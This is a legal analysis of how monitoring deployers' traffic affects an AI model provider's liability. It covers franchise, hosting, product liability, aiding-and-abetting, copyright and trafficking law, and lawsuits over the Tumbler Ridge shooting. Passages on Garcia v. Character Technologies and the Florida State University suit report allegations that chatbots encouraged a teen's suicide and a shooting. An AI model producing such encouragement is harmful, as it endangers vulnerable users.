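Franchisors could avoid liability more easily after 2015, because they could stop giving advice about overtime and still sell pizza. A control-based rule therefore discourages monitoring most when a firm can easily give up the control that creates the liability. A model provider could easily stop reviewing its deployers' instructions, but it would be much less willing to give up the power to end their access. If courts based liability on that power, a provider would gain little by stopping its reviews, though it might refuse to serve risky deployers, as some banks refused to lend to gasoline stations.

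### CompuServe and Prodigy

Online hosts in the early 1990s could easily reduce their risk of liability by not moderating. CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville, written and uploaded by another company. Cubby, a competitor of the newsletter, sued CompuServe for defamation over statements in it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a bookshop or library, which is liable for defamatory material only if it knew or had reason to know about it. CompuServe won because it didn't review the newsletter before it appeared.

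Cubby also argued that CompuServe was vicariously liable because it could remove material that broke its standards. The court rejected that argument for much the same reason as in the franchise cases. The right to remove material gave CompuServe some control over the result, but it didn't make the companies that produced the material its agents.

Prodigy, a rival service, advertised itself as suitable for families. It published content guidelines, used software to screen messages for offensive language, and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. In 1994, an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused a brokerage called Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the brokerage sued for defamation. (Its founder and its president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

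In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had tried to remove offensive posts. A publisher, such as a newspaper, can be liable for what it prints even if it didn't know that the material was defamatory. Prodigy argued that it couldn't review all of the messages its users posted, about 60,000 a day, but the judge thought it had chosen editorial control and had to accept the legal consequences. This left Prodigy worse off than CompuServe, which hadn't tried to remove offensive posts.

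The judge considered whether his ruling would discourage other hosts from moderating. He reasoned that Prodigy moderated to attract families and that the market would compensate it for the extra legal risk. That could be true of a service whose customers will pay enough for moderation. A host that earned little from moderation would have done better to follow CompuServe and not moderate.

### How Section 230 removed the penalty

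*Prodigy* was one trial judge's decision and didn't bind other courts, but Congress responded in less than nine months. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in February 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posts. A separate provision protects a service that acts in good faith to remove material it considers objectionable. In the accompanying report, lawmakers named *Prodigy* as a decision they meant to overrule.

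That dealt with the control problem, but it was less clear whether a host could still be liable, as a bookshop could, once it knew about a post. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) settled the question for most purposes. Somebody had posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and the advertisements gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and complained to America Online repeatedly. He argued that the company was liable because it had known about the posts and dealt with them too slowly.

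A federal appeals court ruled against him. It reasoned in part that liability based on notice would discourage hosts from screening posts, because screening would make them aware of more defamatory material. In effect, the court removed hosts' liability for knowing about defamatory posts as well as their liability for exercising control over what was posted.

Section 230 gives a host no legal reward for moderating, however. America Online won even though Zeran said it had responded badly to his complaints, and a host that ignores every complaint generally has the same protection against such claims as one that investigates every complaint. Hosts that moderate do so mainly to keep users and advertisers, or because they think they should. The lender exemption has the same limitation, since a bank that never inspects its borrower's factory is as protected from liability as one that inspects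 it every month.

Hosts can still face legal claims if they promise to help and then don't. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs. She said a Yahoo employee had promised to have them taken down, and that nothing happened for about two months. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claim for negligent undertaking, but it let her pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken a promise she relied on. A company's lawyer might reasonably conclude that staff should remove such profiles without promising anything.

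### The European rule on knowledge

The European Union instead protects a host until it has actual knowledge of illegal material, and the host must then act quickly to stay protected. If a victim claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. These conditions come from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, and Article 6 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 keeps them.

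Such a rule can give a host two reasons not to look for illegal material. Moderation might make the host seem so involved with its users' material that it no longer counts as neutral, and it could then lose protection for everything it stores. Moderation also gives the host knowledge of particular illegal items, which it then has to deal with.

The EU's Court of Justice recognised both problems in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011). It held that a marketplace could lose its protection by playing an active role, for example by helping sellers promote their offers. It also said that a host could become aware of illegal activity through its own investigation. Ten years later, in a case about YouTube, the court held that using technology to detect copyright infringement didn't by itself make a host active.

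Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host doesn't lose its protection from liability "solely because" it voluntarily looks for illegal content, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. But Article 7 doesn't protect a host that finds illegal content and leaves it up.

Suppose a marketplace checks 10,000 listings, finds 100 that are clearly illegal and removes only 90. Under Article 7, the marketplace doesn't lose its protection for the listings it never checked just because it searched. But it has no protection for the ten it found and left up, and national law decides whether it has to pay anyone for them. If it had never looked, it might still have been protected for all 100.

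This is a smaller deterrent than the one Prodigy faced, and a host can avoid it by removing what it finds. The deterrent matters most to a host that can search much faster than it can review the results, although a flag from unreliable software may not count as actual knowledge.

A European host also can't stay ignorant just by refusing to look, because other people can tell it what it is storing. Under the Digital Services Act, a notice gives the host actual knowledge if it is precise enough for a diligent host to see that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination. That works fairly well for public posts. Outsiders rarely see the traffic between a deployer and a model provider, so a provider under a similar rule would receive fewer notices and could stay ignorant more easily. (Whether the hosting rules cover AI outputs at all is a separate question.)

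### Has Article 7 changed what hosts do?

There is little evidence either way. The largest platforms had to comply with the Act from August 2023 and most other hosts from February 2024. Platforms now report their moderation decisions to a public database and state whether each one followed a complaint or was their own initiative. Most were their own initiative, so the knowledge rule hasn't stopped large platforms from looking. But the database opened in September 2023, so it can't show whether they looked less before they had to comply, and the biggest platforms were already scanning for illegal material on a large scale.

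Even a clear increase would be hard to attribute to Article 7. The same Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, which gives them a separate reason to monitor. The YouTube ruling had also removed some of the legal risk two years earlier. Article 7 is more likely to matter to a small host that can't afford much legal advice and has so far avoided monitoring, but the smallest platforms don't have to report to the database.

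## Which legal claims could reach a model provider for a deployer's conduct?

In the United States, somebody injured by a deployer's app would mostly have to rely on legal claims that courts developed for other businesses. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that federal AI legislation is moving slowly, so suing under existing law is one of the main ways to get compensation soon. The provider might invoke Section 230, which protects a service from liability for what somebody else posts, but a language model composes its own answers. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* found that the protection depends heavily on technical details, such as whether a system only quotes existing text or writes its own.

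### Vicarious liability

To make the provider vicariously liable, the family in the health chatbot example would have to show that the deployer was the provider's agent, acting on its behalf and under its control. The deployer runs the chatbot for its own profit and buys the model as an input, so the claim should usually fail at this first step. But franchisees also run their own businesses, and courts in franchise cases have often focused on control, so a provider would also want to be able to show that it didn't control the deployer.

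Under the test from *Kerl*, a court would ask whether the provider controlled, or had the right to control, the specific part of the deployer's business that caused the harm. Here, that part is the deployer's instructions to the model.

A provider's usage policy that bans dangerous medical advice and requires a qualified person to review answers about medicines is much like Burger King's rule about clearing snow, which didn't make Burger King liable when a franchisee didn't clear it. The deployer still writes its own instructions and decides who reviews the answers. The provider would face more risk of liability if it had to approve every health app's instructions before launch. If those instructions then caused harm, the provider would have had some control over the cause, as McDonald's did over food preparation in *Miller*.

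A right to audit the deployer should matter less, because courts generally don't treat a right to inspect as control over how the work gets done. A provider that reads live traffic learns far more than a franchise inspector who visits twice a year, but it is still only gathering information.

The power to suspend a customer looks more like control because it lets the provider stop the chatbot immediately, but it doesn't let the provider run the deployer's business. Arby's could similarly end its franchisee's licence, and the court didn't treat that as a power to manage the franchisee's staff.

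Monitoring should therefore make little difference to vicarious liability, as long as the deployer keeps control of its own instructions.

Copyright law has a broader kind of vicarious liability that doesn't require an agent. A firm can be liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). In 2001, a federal appeals court said the file-sharing service Napster could be liable for failing to use its ability to patrol its system. A firm in that position can't avoid liability by choosing not to monitor, because the rule considers whether it is able to supervise, even if it never does.

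However, the financial requirement protects many firms. When record companies sued the internet provider Cox over its subscribers' file-sharing, an appeals court rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Deployers usually pay for each use of a model, so infringing requests bring in revenue, but a copyright owner would probably still have to show that the chance to infringe attracted customers or led them to pay more.

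### Product liability

A model provider is more exposed to liability than a franchisor in one respect, because its model generates the chatbot's answers, while a franchisor doesn't cook the franchisee's burgers. The family could therefore argue that the provider sold a defective product, and they wouldn't have to prove that the provider controlled the deployer.

The provider would reply that it sold only one part of the app. Under the component-parts doctrine, a company that supplies a part isn't liable merely because somebody else built a dangerous product with it. The supplier can be liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. Even if the part wasn't defective, the supplier can be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

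If the provider's model gives wrong doses for toddlers under ordinary instructions, the family can argue the model itself is defective. If the model gives them only because the deployer told it to answer every question, the provider will blame the deployer's design. The family would then have to show that a safe model would have refused anyway, or that the provider helped design the app.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this doctrine against a large AI company. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. He shot himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that ran the app, its two founders and Google.

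Google didn't run the app, but the app's founders had developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. They left to start their own company after Google refused to release the model. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing. In August 2024, it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model, and rehired the founders.

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the product liability claim against Google proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). The court said Google would not be liable merely because the app used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the founders first built the app's model at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. On whether Google helped integrate the model into the app, the court relied on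 her allegation that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Garcia alleged that the model was defective because its humanlike manner led her son, Sewell, to read too much into its words.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but the court wasn't prepared to accept that so early in the case.

The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true. Google denied them, and a spokesperson said that it didn't create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The reasoning about cloud services is also open to question, because almost every online business needs servers, and renting them out doesn't normally involve designing the customer's product.

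In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, so no court will now resolve these points in this case. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability and that the companies hadn't disclosed the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The May 2025 ruling therefore remains an early decision by one trial court, and other courts don't have to follow it.

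### What if the provider's engineers help to build the app?

The Florida court contrasted Google with the car seat maker in a 2006 case, *Bearint v. Johnson Controls*. The seat maker had worked with the carmaker Saturn on the design of the seats. The court in that case held that this wasn't substantial participation in integrating them into the car, noting that most components are designed to work within a finished product.

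A provider is probably in the seat maker's position if its engineers only explain how to use the API or help a customer reduce delays. But if two of them spend a month at the health chatbot company and write the instruction never to send people to a doctor, the family could argue that the provider helped create the defect. The family might also have an ordinary negligence claim over the engineers' own work.

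This doesn't penalise a provider for reviewing traffic, but it may discourage it from fixing what it finds. The provider's engineers who know a customer's app well are often the best people to correct a dangerous instruction, but a cautious lawyer might tell them to report the problem and let the customer fix it, even if the customer is likely to do it badly. If the engineers have already helped design the app, though, the provider gains little by stopping them from making it safer.

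A supplier's duties may also continue after the sale. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) points to a rule that sellers may have to warn people if they know, or reasonably should know, that a product they have already sold poses a substantial risk of harm. Monitoring can give a provider the knowledge that triggers this duty, but a provider that doesn't monitor can also have the duty if a reasonable provider would have discovered the risk. Sharkey sees this as a strength of product liability because it pushes companies to keep looking for dangers after release.

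Sharkey also argues that a provider could have to warn about dangers that other firms add to its model, or build safeguards against them. In Sharkey's example, the maker of an image generator learns that users are retraining it on child sexual abuse material. The argument relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that makers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. The comparison has limits because *DeVries* was a maritime case about equipment that required the added part, while a language model works without the deployer's dangerous instructions.

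There is also some doubt about whether AI models are products, because courts have traditionally distinguished products from services and physical goods from intangible ones. Sharkey thinks courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a large scale. If a court disagreed, the family would have to prove negligence.

### Negligence

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI companies strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. He expects most plaintiffs to have to prove negligence by showing that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. This will be harder while people disagree about which AI safety practices are reasonable, but Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it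 has in computer security.

If Calo is right, a provider could be liable for negligence because it failed to monitor. The family would argue that a reasonable provider would have sampled the chatbot's conversations and noticed the bad doses. The provider might reply that it had no duty to supervise an independent business, as the franchisor successfully argued in *Massage Heights*. That argument is weaker when the provider's own model produced the harmful answers, but a court could still decide that the deployer was responsible for checking them.

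A provider that samples traffic with reasonable care but misses the chatbot can use its sampling programme as evidence that it was careful. It is in the worst position if it finds the chatbot and does nothing, as in the original example.

### What might a published safety programme commit a provider to?

A provider that announces a safety programme may also expose itself to a claim for negligent undertaking. The franchise cases suggest that if its website says it scans all medical traffic for dangerous advice and suspends offenders within 24 hours, a court would look at what the provider took on. That might include the promised suspensions as well as the scanning, as in *Martin*, where McDonald's had failed to follow up on its own security advice.

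The announcement alone wouldn't be enough. The family's best argument would still be that the deployer relied on the programme and dropped its own checks. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, a firm can also be liable if it took over a duty that somebody else owed to the victim. A contract committing the provider to do the deployer's medical safety checks would come much closer to that than a general statement on a website.

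A provider can reduce this risk by promising less, for example by saying that it "may" review traffic and publishing no deadline for acting. But vague wording makes the programme less useful to deployers, who can't tell which checks they still need to do themselves. A better way to limit the risk is to say exactly what the programme covers. A provider could state that it scans for child abuse material and help with weapons but doesn't check medical answers. Deployers would then have no good reason to rely on it to check doses.

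In *Taylor v. Chicago Housing Authority*, a contract that required experienced guards didn't by itself create a duty to the public. By the same reasoning, a provider whose usage policy requires human review of medical answers hasn't necessarily undertaken to make sure the review happens.

### Knowingly helping a customer do wrong

A provider can also be liable for aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. This claim fits better when a deployer uses a model to run a fraud than when it carelessly gives bad medical advice. The US Supreme Court has recently made such claims hard to win against companies that sell the same thing to everyone.

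In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack argued that social media companies had helped the group by letting its supporters recruit and raise money on their platforms. The companies allegedly knew about this and did too little to remove the accounts. The Supreme Court ordered the suit dismissed because the companies had treated ISIS supporters like their other users and at most had stood by while the supporters misused the platforms.

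In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to guns. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers who sold illegally to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. It also accused them of not monitoring dealers' sales and of taking a "see-no-evil, hear-no-evil, speak-no-evil approach". The Court ruled unanimously for the manufacturers. It accepted that a responsible manufacturer might decide to monitor its dealers, but described a failure to do so as "passive nonfeasance", which rarely counts as aiding and abetting.

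Under these decisions, a provider that never monitors its deployers is fairly safe from this kind of claim, and monitoring could weaken its position. Mexico lost partly because it couldn't plausibly show that the manufacturers, which sold through distributors, knew which dealers were breaking the law. A model provider usually sells directly to the deployer, and its reviewers may have a file on that deployer.

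The Court said it was "far from clear" that selling to a known lawbreaker on ordinary terms could ever be aiding and abetting. It contrasted the gun manufacturers with a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a doctor who distributed it illegally. The pharmacy sold him 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. It also gave him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and continued after the authorities warned it. A provider that gives a suspicious deployer volume discounts and extra engineering help would look more like the pharmacy than the gun manufacturers.

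Florida's version of the claim, which the court applied in *Garcia*, requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. The court cited two bank cases that show how investigating can hurt a company. In one, a bank that had ignored warning signs on a customer's account didn't have actual knowledge. In the other, a bank's fraud investigator had examined an account and quickly noticed unusual activity, so victims of a Ponzi scheme could plausibly allege that the bank knew about the scheme. But the second bank would have faced much less legal risk if it had closed the account.

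The court also let the aiding and abetting claim against Google continue. It said Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. It also thought Google had done more than Twitter, because it had adapted its services to Character.AI's particular needs.

The bank cases fit the 2023 warning in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that rules based on a company's state of mind can reward it for not asking questions. Developers regularly look for dangerous answers by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. If a later victim has to prove what the developer knew, the test results may be the best evidence available. The paper opposed both broad immunity and broad liability, and recommended rules that encourage investment in specific safety measures.

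Staying ignorant doesn't always protect a provider from liability, however. Ochoa explains that in patent law, wilful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge. A company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoids finding out. A provider probably doesn't meet this test just because it never built a monitoring system, but it might if it strongly suspects a particular deployer of fraud and tells its staff to stop reading that deployer's traffic.

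### Cox and copyright

In March 2026, the Supreme Court went further in protecting internet providers from copyright claims. Record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices alleging that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with warnings and could end in termination. Over two years, it terminated 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

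The Supreme Court held that Cox wasn't liable for contributing to the infringement. Under the majority's rule, a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. To prove that intent, a copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it, not just that the provider knew particular customers were infringing.

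If courts apply this rule to model providers, monitoring will barely increase their exposure to this claim, because it mainly adds knowledge. It might even help slightly, since the Court mentioned Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that Cox hadn't encouraged infringement. But a provider that did nothing would normally be safe too. In a separate opinion, Justice Sotomayor objected that internet companies could now serve every infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement", according to Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*.

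Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder has no contact with a buyer after the sale, but an internet company has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it when it learns what they are doing. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a model provider, which processes every request a deployer sends.

### Salesforce and tailored support

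Salesforce, a business software company, fared worse in court. It sold customer-management software to Backpage, a classified advertising website that made nearly all of its money from adult advertisements and became notorious for sex trafficking. In 2016, a trafficker advertised a 13-year-old girl on the site. She and her mother later sued Salesforce under the federal trafficking statute that victims have used against hotel franchisors. The statute covers firms that should have known about the trafficking.

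In *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc.* (2023), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the suit proceed in an opinion by Judge Hamilton. The complaint alleged that Salesforce had designed software for Backpage's particular needs, consulted its managers at least five times and helped it to grow. The court reasoned that these facts suggested Salesforce should have known what Backpage's business was, and showed that Salesforce had taken part in it. Newspapers and public officials had for years described Backpage as a trafficking site, which also suggested that Salesforce should have known.

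Salesforce argued that it could be liable only if it also knew, or had reason to know, about this particular girl. The court rejected the argument because it would let a company "simply bury its head in the sand" by working only with high-level data. A court could reject the same argument from a model provider that looks only at a deployer's total usage, at least if the provider already has good reason to think that the deployer is trafficking people.

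The case then went back to the trial court, which had dismissed it in 2022. In January 2026, the court let it continue. Goldman (2026) explains in *Salesforce Still Can't Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims* that the court wouldn't count answering a question about a specific feature as taking part in the customer's business, but Salesforce had regularly helped Backpage configure and tailor the software. Goldman worries that many vendors could now be liable for ordinary services and would have to judge whether their customers' businesses are legal, often with little information.

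*Salesforce* and *Cox* give providers different incentives. Under *Cox*, a provider can know a great deal about its customers without being liable for their infringement, as long as it doesn't encourage infringement or tailor its service to infringing uses. Under *Salesforce*, a provider can be liable for what it should have known, so avoiding knowledge protects it less. It can lower its risk by refusing to help suspicious customers or by giving every customer the same limited support. But a provider would learn what a customer does by working closely with it, so a provider that keeps its distance for legal reasons may miss some serious wrongdoing.

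The Seventh Circuit was interpreting one statute and noted that *Taamneh* involved a more demanding standard, so its ruling doesn't make providers generally liable for what they should have known about their customers. The 2023 and 2026 decisions addressed only what the plaintiffs alleged, so Salesforce can still contest the facts.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

European law will soon make it harder for a provider to treat a model as finished once it goes on sale. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including software used over the internet. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not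 that anyone was careless.

A model inside a deployer's app could count as a component. If a defective component made the app defective, the injured person could claim against the model's provider as well as the deployer. The provider would have a defence if the defect came from the app's design. In the chatbot example, the provider would blame the deployer's instructions, and the family would say that the model should have refused to follow them. The provider might also argue that a wrong dose is only information, which the directive's recitals say is not a product.

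Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. Under the new rules, they lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, and the product was still within their control. A manufacturer keeps control if it can supply updates, even if it never does. A provider that runs a model on its own servers therefore stays exposed to claims over such defects for as long as it offers the model. A company that lets others download and run the model may lose control much sooner.

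This is another rule that attaches liability to control, but it shouldn't discourage monitoring much. A provider that sells access through an API can't easily give up its ability to update the model, just as banks couldn't easily give up their power over borrowers, and reading a deployer's traffic doesn't add to that ability. Avoiding knowledge of a defect doesn't help the provider either. Manufacturers can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this defense depends on what was discoverable, not on what the company knew. Monitoring also gives a provider a chance to fix the model before more people get hurt.

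The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country is late, victims will generally have to use its older rules until it passes the new ones. The new rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some damage to property and data. They won't help someone who lost only money because of a deployer's bad advice.

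### How monitoring affects each claim

The table shows how monitoring a deployer's traffic is likely to change a provider's legal exposure. Most of these effects are predictions, because the main authorities generally involve other kinds of business.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Main authority | Likely effect of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The deployer was the provider's agent, and the provider controlled the activity that caused the harm | *Kerl* | Little change, unless the provider takes over that activity |
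| Vicarious copyright infringement | The provider could supervise the infringement and had a direct financial interest in it | *Napster* | Lowers exposure if the provider stops what it finds |
| Defective component | The model was defective and caused the harm | *Garcia* | Lowers exposure if the provider fixes defects |
| Integration of a component | The provider took a substantial part in a design that made the app defective | *Garcia* | Little change, unless the provider helps to redesign the app |
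| Negligence | The provider had a duty of care, and its carelessness caused the harm | General negligence law | Lowers exposure if the provider acts on what it finds, and raises it if it doesn't |
| Negligent undertaking | The provider took on a protective task and did it carelessly, and this increased the risk or somebody relied on it | *Martin* | Raises exposure, especially if the provider promises to follow up and doesn't |
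| Aiding and abetting | The provider knowingly gave substantial help to a wrongdoer; federal law also requires intent | *Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson* | Raises exposure if the provider keeps helping a customer it has identified as a wrongdoer |
| Contributory copyright infringement | The provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it | *Cox* | Little change |
| Benefiting from sex trafficking | The provider took part in a business, knowingly benefited, and should have known about the trafficking | *Salesforce* | Lowers exposure if the provider cuts off traffickers, and raises it if it keeps supporting them |
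| EU product liability | A defect in the model or app caused the damage | Directive 2024/2853 | Lowers exposure if the provider fixes defects |

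## Has what a provider learned by monitoring been used against it in court?

Plaintiffs have begun to cite what providers learned by monitoring, but mostly in suits about people who used a chatbot directly rather than through a business customer's product. The largest group of cases concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had reviewed and closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting but hadn't told the police. The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a warning.

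### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI has said that it banned her account in June 2025 and that she kept using ChatGPT through another account she opened. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted police to the banned account.

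OpenAI has also explained why it didn't call the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that OpenAI discussed the account internally and decided that it didn't meet the company's threshold for a referral, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

The plaintiffs allege much more than this. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports their claims that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team reviewed it and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled the team. The plaintiffs also say the decision was up to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and that OpenAI put its reputation ahead of safety.

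Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Even if Kwon is right, the safety team may still have recommended a referral, and that is the allegation most likely to hurt OpenAI with a jury. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff debated alerting the police and decided against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on coverage by TechCrunch. That gives part of the allegation some outside support, but a debate among staff doesn't establish that executives overruled the safety team, and nobody has proved that in court.

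### The claims and OpenAI's answer

The families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. They accused the company of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the attack, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

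The province filed its own suit on 21 September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes its claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the tragedy. The province also alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while its protections were "inadequate and unenforced". This second argument resembles the one that succeeded against Domino's, which had set up a robbery-prevention programme to protect people but had run it carelessly.

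OpenAI first argued that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong country. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, in motions filed in September, the company said British Columbia's courts should hear the cases because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This list suggests that OpenAI may later argue that other institutions had a better chance to stop the shooter. If the cases move, British Columbia's law may determine whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

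In December, OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no such duty. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it lacked the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI also defended ChatGPT's answers, saying that it refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI added that she complained about updates to the model in autumn 2025, said she would switch to another company's AI, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

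Those figures show that a provider's records can also help it, since OpenAI could hardly have counted the refusals without keeping the conversations. But the plaintiffs could use the same number to argue that a company whose product refuses one person 1,800 times ought to notice that person, especially if it has banned her before.

### The fight over the chat logs

OpenAI tried to keep her conversations with ChatGPT out of the public record, but on 3 December the federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to seal them in full. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI had relied on the continuing police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a US statute restricting disclosure of electronic communications. Corley noted that the police hadn't asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the US statute covers ChatGPT. She allowed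 narrow redactions, mainly of advice about making weapons, and ordered the release of the rest of the filings on 8 December.

A provider therefore can't count on keeping such records private until a court decides whether it did anything wrong. Chat logs show what the user and the model wrote, and a provider that stores conversations has them even if its staff never read them. Review files also show what staff thought, such as a recommendation to call the police, but they exist only if staff review conversations. A provider that monitored less would create fewer review files but still have the logs.

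### Does knowing about a threat create a duty to act?

American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The psychotherapist's duty is an exception, and it comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient, Prosenjit Poddar, told his doctors at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him and let him go, and he later killed her.

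The court held that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is likely to attack a particular person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lior counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect and another 17 that permit them to.

Lior would extend a narrow version of this duty to AI companies. Therapists have to break a promise of confidentiality to give a warning, while users of a general-purpose chatbot expect less confidentiality. Lior considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because software flagged the conversations and people then reviewed them.

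OpenAI has good arguments too. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, and a company's reviewers have only text to go on. People often write about violence online, so a company that reported every alarming user would report many who were never going to hurt anyone. Poddar had also named his victim, while a chatbot user may describe violence without naming anybody. And in *Tarasoff*, telling the police didn't prevent the killing, so the province will have to show that a call eight months before the attack would have changed what happened.

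The effect on monitoring depends on which rule the court chooses. If it agrees with OpenAI that there is no duty, a provider could review its users' conversations without becoming responsible for warning their victims. If it finds a duty that begins only when staff have recognised a threat, providers will have a reason to keep dangerous conversations away from their staff. *Tarasoff* also covers what a therapist "should" have determined, and under a similar rule providers would gain less from ignorance. Lior acknowledges that a broad duty could lead companies to stop monitoring, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness now that the harm is well known.

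The flag matters less to the aiding and abetting claims, because those require substantial help as well as knowledge. OpenAI's review may be evidence that it knew something about the danger, but it then closed the account, which is the opposite of helping. The plaintiffs would do better to focus on the second account, but they would need to show that OpenAI knew who was using it or what she was planning.

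### What changes when there is no flag?

OpenAI is making a different argument in a federal lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The woman who sued alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI wants the suit dismissed because it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

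The second of these arguments appears in both cases, but the first is much easier to make when no reviewer has looked at the account and banned the user. OpenAI could still argue that it didn't know Van Rootselaar would attack a school, since a disturbing conversation isn't a definite plan. But it would have to explain to a jury why it banned her over her conversations but didn't think they were serious enough to report.

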